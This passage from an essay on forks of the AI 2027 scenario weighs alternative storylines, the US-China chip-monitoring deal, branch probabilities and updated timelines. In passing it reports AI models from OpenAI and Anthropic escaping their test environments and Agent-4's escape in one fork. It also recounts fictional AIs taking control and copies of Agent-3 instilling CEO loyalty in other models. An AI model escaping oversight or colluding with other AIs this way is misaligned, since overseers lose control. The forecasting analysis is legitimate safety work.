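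This couldn't happen on AI 2027's dates. The committee votes on Agent-4 a year before that election, and in the Race ending humans have lost control by the time the candidates debate. The deal also needs monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop, longer than the whole takeoff in AI 2027. A writer who wanted to move Plan A to 2027 would need a stopgap, such as shutting down 90% of the world's AI compute, as happens in Veld's fork.

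Astral Codex Ten describes how the deal works:

1. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records help with the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips into data centers that inspectors from both countries can audit.
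4. They agree on a ceiling for how capable AI may become, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts and spend years using those AIs to work on alignment.

The authors think China would agree because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of a new data center, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) write-up of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

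The obvious weakness is the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026) estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would go through the takeoff about six times more slowly, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If China had 16% of the world's AI compute and hid 1.5% of that, its secret project would have about 1/80 of the compute of a company with 20% of the world total, which is OpenBrain's share in AI 2027. If Larsen's figure also holds for much larger cuts, the secret takeoff would be about 30 times slower, or 11 times at the low end of the range, so a takeoff that normally lasts a year would take more than a decade. That agrees with the project's own estimate and is one reason the scenario doesn't delay superintelligence much beyond 2040.

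Davidson objects that the deal piles up "dry tinder". The world would keep building data centers while the rules stopped anyone from using them for a takeoff, so if the rules broke down, the takeoff would be faster than if there had never been a deal. Plan A's answer is for both sides to destroy the data centers built since the deal if it collapses. Larsen also suggests a version of Plan A that limits compute itself, which would be easier to enforce.

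Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would like the deal because it would get access to American research and time to catch up, but these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment.

Kokotajlo himself regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement with China, apart from a modest transparency law in 2027. He now thinks serious domestic regulation should come first, and that China would be more likely to join a system that already worked in America.

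### Predicting and recommending

The AI Futures Project described *AI 2027* as "not a recommendation or exhortation" and said the scenario's goal was accuracy. *AI 2040* is mostly a recommendation. It doesn't expect governments to carry out Plan A, but it does predict what would happen if they did.

Any fork can make the same distinction between prediction and recommendation. Readers can fairly ask how likely the changed assumption is in a fork that predicts, but a recommended change can be unlikely as long as the person or government concerned could actually make it.

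| Text | What it predicts | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Leaders and the public ignore the warnings | Slowing AI down, though Harms doesn't expect it |
| Buterin | Strong defenses would be possible with AI 2027's technology | Building them and spreading them widely |
| Shanzson | Accidents and a pandemic lead to a pause | Better coordination until a new president takes office |
| *AI 2040* | The effects of a deal between America and China | The deal |

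Kokotajlo and Buterin talk past each other partly because Buterin is both predicting and recommending in his response. Kokotajlo is questioning a prediction when he asks who would build the defenses in the Race ending. Buterin's strongest answer would be to recommend that governments start building them now, before the AIs can interfere. Buterin concedes that it would be very hard to give everyone a loyal AI assistant in so little time.

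Friedman's objection concerns America's choices, which *AI 2040* assumes rather than forecasts. It can't show that the forecast is wrong, but a recommendation that no president could follow would be useless. The authors evidently think one could. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Timewell gives 3–15%, with racing ahead as the most likely path at 25–50%. Even if Plan A happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%. Using the higher range for Plan A, the chance that the world adopts something like it and avoids total catastrophe is therefore about 4–17%.

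Larsen would like to see many more scenarios of both kinds, including variants of Plan A that change one of its assumptions. One variant would start with domestic regulation, as Kokotajlo now prefers. Another would have governments develop the most advanced AI in a single international project.

### What could settle it

Polls can't yet show whether the public will become much more concerned about AI. In AI 2027, only 5% of Americans call AI the most important problem in April 2027, so the low rankings that a reader cited against Veld's fork fit AI 2027 as well as they fit Harms. Polls from the following six months will be the test, because the share quadruples over that period in AI 2027.

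Harms also offered an even-odds bet that Congress would pass no law seriously addressing existential risk from AI within 30 months, a period ending around October 2027, the month of the committee's vote. Harms could win even if AI 2027 came true on schedule, because the government in that story acts through a committee, not a law. The bet is a better test of Veld's fork, in which Congress passes a law in the summer of 2027, although people would argue about whether it was serious enough.

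The response to an incident would be more informative. If Harms is right, officials will ask for better oversight and the companies will carry on. If AI 2027 is right, some company will at least come close to losing the use of its best model. Statements of concern would fit either prediction, since they don't commit anyone to act.

The record so far is mixed. In 2025, American lawmakers rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Buterin welcomed that, but noted that SB-1047, an earlier bill to regulate AI, had also failed. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments. Harms had expected AIs to be attempting this by August 2027 and only alignment researchers to care, which was too pessimistic about the reaction. Within weeks of *AI 2040*'s release on 9 July, 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition calling for the government to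 be able to slow AI development and to coordinate this with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic more or less endorsed it. Kokotajlo called this very encouraging, because until recently the companies had basically planned to race. He testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, according to Timewell.

These are mostly signs that insiders and some officials are worried, and none shows a government making a company slow down. Harms's account of what leaders ask for has held up better than the prediction that nobody would care. After volunteers traced agents on the open web, OpenAI first responded by promising a framework for disclosing such events, which is a form of oversight.

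In a fork that started from the world of December 2026, company staff and a few officials would therefore be worried before most of the public was. That fits *AI 2040* and Veld's fork, in which the White House takes the most drastic steps. It fits Shanzson's fork less well, because regulators there act only after accidents have made headlines.

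## Judging what a fork shows

Readers can learn a lot from an unlikely fork and nothing from a plausible one, so how likely a fork sounds is a poor way to judge it. It matters more whether readers can compare the fork with AI 2027, and how much of AI 2027 still holds. Veld and Shanzson, for example, disagree about what would make a government act, and readers tend to prefer whichever story sounds more likely.

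### What forking gains and costs

Forking AI 2027 saves work because the writer doesn't need to invent the companies, estimate the supply of chips or explain why China wants OpenBrain's weights. CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and consulted 20 experts, while Yitz posted a fork of AI 2027 three days after the original came out. This comparison overstates the saving, since CFG wrote ten endings and Yitz stopped before reaching one.

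Forks also give people who disagree a common set of names and dates. When Kokotajlo asked Buterin who would build the defenses in the Race ending, both knew which AIs would be in charge by 2028. A reader who finds Kastner's ending far-fetched can go through the story month by month and may find that their doubts begin in August 2027, when copies of Agent-3 give other models a lasting loyalty to the CEO. Readers comparing two unrelated scenarios can't trace a disagreement to a particular month in this way.

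The reader of a fork has to know AI 2027 first, and any mistake before the branch point carries over. A collection of forks also looks more varied than it is. The six forks of AI 2027 have different middles and endings but the same starting assumptions, including an American company in the lead. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) describes how people who use scenarios are prone to anchoring, a bias in which a first estimate becomes the basis for all later ones. Anchoring is more likely when planners work from a single scenario.

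### Comparing branches without believing the trunk

AI 2027 is unlikely to come true as written, and its authors knew that. Lifland told Filan that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones but more useful to think through. A skeptic might still ask why it matters how a fork of an unlikely story turns out.

Readers can compare two branches without an opinion about the shared story that leads up to them. Suppose that if the world follows AI 2027 up to the October 2027 vote, the committee has a 60% chance of keeping Agent-4 running and a 40% chance of shutting it down. All numbers in this example are invented.

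| Chance of the trunk | Trunk, then Agent-4 keeps running | Trunk, then shutdown | First divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.04% | 1.5 |

Two people who disagree twentyfold about AI 2027 can still agree that one branch is one and a half times as likely as the other. In general, for branches A and B:

P(trunk and A) / P(trunk and B) = P(A given trunk) / P(B given trunk)

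The chance of the trunk multiplies both the top and the bottom of the first fraction, so it cancels out.

Readers can compare the probabilities of two forks directly only if both branch from the same point. Ånestrand's fork leaves AI 2027 in mid-2026 and Kastner's in July 2027. To compare them as of mid-2026, readers have to multiply the probability of Kastner's change by the chance that the year in between goes as AI 2027 describes. If that chance is 30%, and each writer's change has a 5% chance once its branch point arrives, Ånestrand's change is more than three times as likely as Kastner's (5% against 1.5%).

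The ratio also depends on conditions in the trunk. The committee hesitates to shut Agent-4 down because DeepCent is only two months behind. If the real gap were eight months, a vote to stop might be much more likely than 40%. A reader can ignore errors in the trunk that don't affect the branch, such as a wrong product launch date, but not an error in the size of the lead.

A fork can't be more likely than its trunk. If the trunk has a 2% chance, the fork has the same chance only if its change was certain to follow, and a smaller chance otherwise. Forks usually seem more likely than their trunks, though, because a sensible change makes the whole story more believable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, one cause is what psychologists call the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate an event as more likely if it is easy to imagine.

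Each added event lowers a fork's total probability further. A fork with ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, has about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power), even if the trunk is certain. But steps that nearly follow from earlier ones barely lower the total. If four of the ten have an 80% chance and the other six have 98%, the total is about 36%. So a long fork isn't necessarily bad if the writer adds few independent surprises. Veld thought the treaty near the end of the fork could just as plausibly have collapsed. By that estimate, the treaty step alone halves the chance of everything after it.

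Showing that a fork's plot is improbable doesn't show that its ending is, because other plots could lead to the same ending. Kastner's team gave a range of 2–20% for a CEO becoming dictator by any route, and Kastner's plot is one route.

The trunk's probability also matters when someone wants to act on a fork. Suppose making the committee more independent would cut the chance of a vote to continue from 60% to 50%. That is a large gain within the story, but if the trunk has a 2% chance of happening, the reform improves the world's prospects by only 0.2 percentage points, unless it also helps in other futures. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason to prefer policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and to write scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points.

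### How forks go wrong

A fork inherits the errors of the scenario it branches from. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's American rivals three to nine months behind, but the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the real gap between the top companies was zero to two months. Kastner says that the plot needs one company to be well ahead, so readers can see the problem. They are more likely to miss an error when a plot depends on a number that the writer never mentions. Writers can guard against this by listing the conditions their plot needs and checking each one before choosing a branch point, since correcting one may make the planned branch impossible.

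Forks also agree because they inherit the same errors. Several have China stealing Agent-2 in early 2027, but this is no further evidence for such a theft, since the event comes from AI 2027 in every case.

Another common failure is to change several things at once, so that readers can't tell which change caused the ending. Veld's fork makes two main changes, and two of the four possible combinations have no scenario. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that governments have made little use of forecasts partly because forecasts rarely show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different diplomatic strategy. A fork with one change answers one such question. If a writer needs two changes,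 a page on how the story would go with each change alone would largely make up for the missing scenarios.

Borrowed endings are harder to spot, because a familiar ending feels natural. The standard example is Consensus-1, which returns in forks whose middles have little in common. A character or institution from AI 2027 that appears on schedule, even though the events that produced it are gone, is a warning sign. The AI Futures Project suggests asking at every step what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone has already done what serves them best, given what the others are doing. Asking the second question usually reveals when a writer has the Chinese government sign a treaty only because the treaty was in AI 2027.

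One reader of the project's post objected that this test doesn't work for leaders such as Trump, whose tariffs and export policies seemed to the reader to come from ego or whim. The project had partly anticipated this, writing in a footnote that people don't always act in their own interest, but that a scenario should explain why when they don't. That seems right. A fork can start from the premise of an irrational president, but it shouldn't make the president irrational partway through because the plot needs it.

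Some forks, such as Yitz's, stop before the outcome. Policy slogans often leave out the outcome too. The essayist Gwern, whom the AI Futures Project quotes, asks what America would do after beating China to human-level AI by a year. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a license or just enjoy the economic growth, and "win the race" doesn't specify which. A writer who has run out of time can summarize the remaining years in a page, which is enough to say who ends up in control. The project considers even a one-page scenario better than nothing.

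The last failure is a lack of independence, since two of the six forks came from the AI Futures Project itself. CFG's scenarios aren't forks, but they are also less independent of AI 2027 than they look, because Lifland and Kokotajlo belonged to CFG's expert group and CFG compared its assumptions about compute with AI 2027's figure of 3.4-fold growth a year. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasting of advanced AI relies on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they want more historians of technology, cognitive scientists and statistically minded economists involved.

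Hundreds of people reviewed AI 2027, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about language models, but reviewers can only comment on a plot that someone else has chosen. It would be better to give the shared story up to the branch point to someone who disagrees, and have that person write the next six months without seeing the existing version. An event that appears in both versions has some support beyond one person's imagination.

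### What happens when the base ages

Most of AI 2027's trunk is now in the past. Four of the six forks branch off at dates that have already passed, and only Veld's (January 2027) and Kastner's (July 2027) branch off later.

The AI Futures Project writes a detailed story about the future, waits, checks whether events are going in roughly the same direction and, if so, estimates their pace relative to the story. Its February 2026 grading post put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the story's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in a note added to the post in July. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%.

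The February figure depends heavily on the averaging method. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The authors preferred to average within categories first, so that compute wouldn't dominate, and got 58–66%.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What the project found |
|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% when the story came out |
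| $18 billion in annualized revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI got there by October 2025 |
| American rivals three to nine months behind | Zero to two months |
| AI helps a lot with coding in early 2026 | Very close |
| China merges its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| OpenBrain is secure against criminal hacking groups | Anthropic and OpenAI can't yet secure themselves against current AI agents |

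On the coding test, AI made about a fifth of the predicted gain. Forecasters outside the project also expected too much progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey whose respondents expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the real score was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, so they weren't too optimistic about everything.

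The project says its biggest error was its prediction about public concern over AI. The survey it had chosen to follow showed no increase, although the authors think AI has become much more prominent than a year earlier. For now, that survey supports Harms's view that the public stays indifferent.

A single figure for pace, such as 75%, works only for events that are late. The merger of China's AI companies may never happen, and moving the dates back doesn't fix a fork that depends on it, such as Krym's Taiwan calculation. A writer who updates a fork should treat late events separately from ones that may never happen.

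The project's forecasts have changed much more than its scores for the past. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought each milestone had a 50% chance of happening. The figures up to January 2026 for the first milestone come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
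|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental work | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated coder | Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The dates moved later throughout 2025 and earlier throughout 2026, then jumped on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance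 of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

In that update, all the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. In AI 2027, Agent-4 reaches about that level in September 2027. The update's authors also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

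In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mowshowitz warns against any plan that needs more time than that, and equally against one that fails if the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

These revisions affect the forks very unevenly.

| Fork | What ties it to particular dates | What a takeoff in 2027 would do to it |
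|---|---|---|
| Yitz | A crash in 2025 and the loss of Taiwanese chips in early 2026 | It needs a new shock, and soon |
| Krym, *AI 202X* | An economic crisis in September 2025 | The opening is out of date, but models could still come to share a moral outlook |
| Ånestrand | An open release in mid-2026 | Agent-4's escape would still fit, but there may be no year of weaker rogue AIs before it |
| Shanzson | Accidents from early 2028 and a new president in 2029 | The accidents come too late |
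| Kastner | Almost nothing | It fits, if one company pulls ahead |
| Veld | America's lead over China in chips | It fits |

A year ago, the main weakness of Kastner's and Veld's forks seemed to be that they kept the original dates. Those dates are now an advantage, though partly by luck. If the takeoff comes before China has built its own chip industry, Krym's forecast that the United States will lose its lead through war is less pressing. So is a race between equals around 2030, which Lifland's forecasts still supported in August.

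*AI 2040* has a bigger problem, although it came out only in July. Its plan depends on the 2028 election, which comes too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. The November update now calls for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

The first wave in Ånestrand's fork would start in December 2026 at 75% of AI 2027's pace, or in March 2027 at 65%. If it hasn't started by December, that will begin to count against the fork.

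Fork writers can count time from milestones, writing "four months after the superhuman coder" instead of "July 2027", so that the timing still makes sense if the coder's expected arrival moves from 2027 to 2029 and back. Elections, treaties and chip factory construction follow the calendar, so a writer who moves the milestones has to check how those events line up with the takeoff. When a fork's branch point has passed, the writer can often keep the mechanism and apply it to the present world. Ånestrand's market for stolen weights, for instance, could start from any leak.

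### Other ways to get varied futures

A tabletop exercise produces forks quickly. The AI Futures Project has run its own more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 people playing for four hours. Every run starts in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China is running a stolen copy. Each run is in effect a fork with the same branch point and different decisions. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

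Each player looks after one role, so somebody always has a reason to break a treaty or exploit a weakness. A lone writer can easily overlook such reasons. But nobody controls what changes from run to run, so two runs may end differently because one group had a cautious president, a better hacker or less time. Thirty runs are also too few to rule much out, since something that never happened in any of them could still have a nearly 10% chance per run.

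RAND runs shorter exercises and repeats them. Girven (2025) counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine crisis scenarios, or about six per scenario. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, in which a simulated committee of senior American officials has to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Repeating a scenario shows how much the outcome depends on who takes part. Ånestrand's fork would be a good one to test this way, since its ending requires two governments to cooperate in response to Agent-4's escape.

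Scenario sets try to cover the possibilities more evenly. CFG's *The future of AI* bases its five scenarios on two axes, the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers, which summarize a longer process.

CFG started with 25 factors and cut them to nine that were as independent as possible, such as whether a method exists for aligning very capable AI. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. It then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, such as an arms race without automated AI research, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios. Scenarios with similar beginnings share the same text until a distinctive event separates them, so the set contains small forks.

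CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some expert reviewers thought the world might instead stay divided for a long time without a war, so CFG wrote both endings. That is a good way to handle an ending the writer had taken for granted.

CFG left several factors that fork writers like to change out of its final nine. It classed a crisis over Taiwan, a public backlash, poor security at AI companies and a sudden takeoff as "upstream", meaning that they matter mainly through their effects on other factors. That makes them bad axes for a grid, where each factor should vary separately, but good places to start a fork, because the writer can follow the many consequences of one event.

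The grid is also too coarse to capture the changes some forks make. CFG counts a company as a clear front-runner only if it is at least a year ahead. OpenBrain's lead is shorter than that in both AI 2027 and Veld's fork, so both get the same answer on this question, even though the close race is one of Veld's two main changes.

CFG deliberately gave no probabilities. The British government's science office, GO-Science, also wrote five scenarios, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which replace a 2023 set that AI progress had overtaken. It says the five aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future will contain elements of each. Scenarios like these are useful for testing a policy against different conditions, but nobody can work out how much more likely one is than another if both can partly happen. The ratio in the invented example makes sense because its two branches come from one vote and exclude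 each other.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, published two scenarios called AI Pathways. One describes a future with powerful AI tools that don't act on their own. The other, which Buterin contributed to, describes his idea of decentralized progress that favors defense. This second scenario is close to the one Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write, but it doesn't branch from AI 2027, so it can't show how anyone would build the defenses once OpenBrain's AIs are working against them.

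Foresight worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to publish questions about milestones in each of the project's pathways, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Outsiders can then give odds on single events without accepting the whole story. None of the six forks has anything similar, but their writers could copy the idea.

### Criticism of detailed scenarios

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, admits in its post on scenario scrutiny that a story doesn't show which parts its writers are sure of. A sentence like "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" doesn't work in a story. A story also doesn't show which details matter, so critics can spend weeks on one that doesn't, as they did with AI 2027's humanoid robots. The project recommends footnotes and supplements, but a fork writer can more simply state the changed assumption at the top and say which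 later events depend on it.

The project also warns that writing out a scenario in detail may make someone surer of it while they are still confused about the parts the story skips. Outside reviewers can find those gaps, but that helps only if the writer wants to hear about them.

Writing a scenario in detail still exposes weaknesses that general arguments hide. While planning *AI 2040*, the authors wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They noticed that much of the technology for checking such an agreement didn't exist, so they added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it. This also changed which policies they recommended for the present.

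The project applies the same test to a proposal that AI companies should be legally liable for harm. It places the proposal in AI 2027 in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain must choose between running an AI it can't trust and losing its lead to DeepCent. Liability might have stopped some risky products earlier, but it doesn't help with that choice. Defenders can reply that they worry about criminals misusing AI, not about a race, and the project accepts this reply. The two sides then disagree about which future is likely, a question that is easier to discuss than whether liability is good.

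A fork that recommends something should pass this test, but passing proves little. The project compares it to bidding for a construction contract, where blueprints and cost estimates are required but don't by themselves earn a firm the job. A writer may also bend the story until the favored policy works, so the project suggests asking how far the writer had to distort the main scenario before the policy made any difference. If it took a lot of distortion, the fork is evidence against the policy.

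### A checklist

1. Where does the fork leave AI 2027, and does it match AI 2027 until then?
2. Can the writer state the change in one sentence?
3. Which facts in the trunk does the plot need, and are they still true?
4. Which later events follow from the change, and how many are new assumptions?
5. Does anything from AI 2027 reappear after its cause has gone?
6. Does everyone act in their own interest, and if not, does the writer explain why?
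7. Does the story continue until it's clear who is in control?
8. Would the lesson survive if the takeoff came three years later?
9. Has anyone who disagrees with the writer tried to write the same months?
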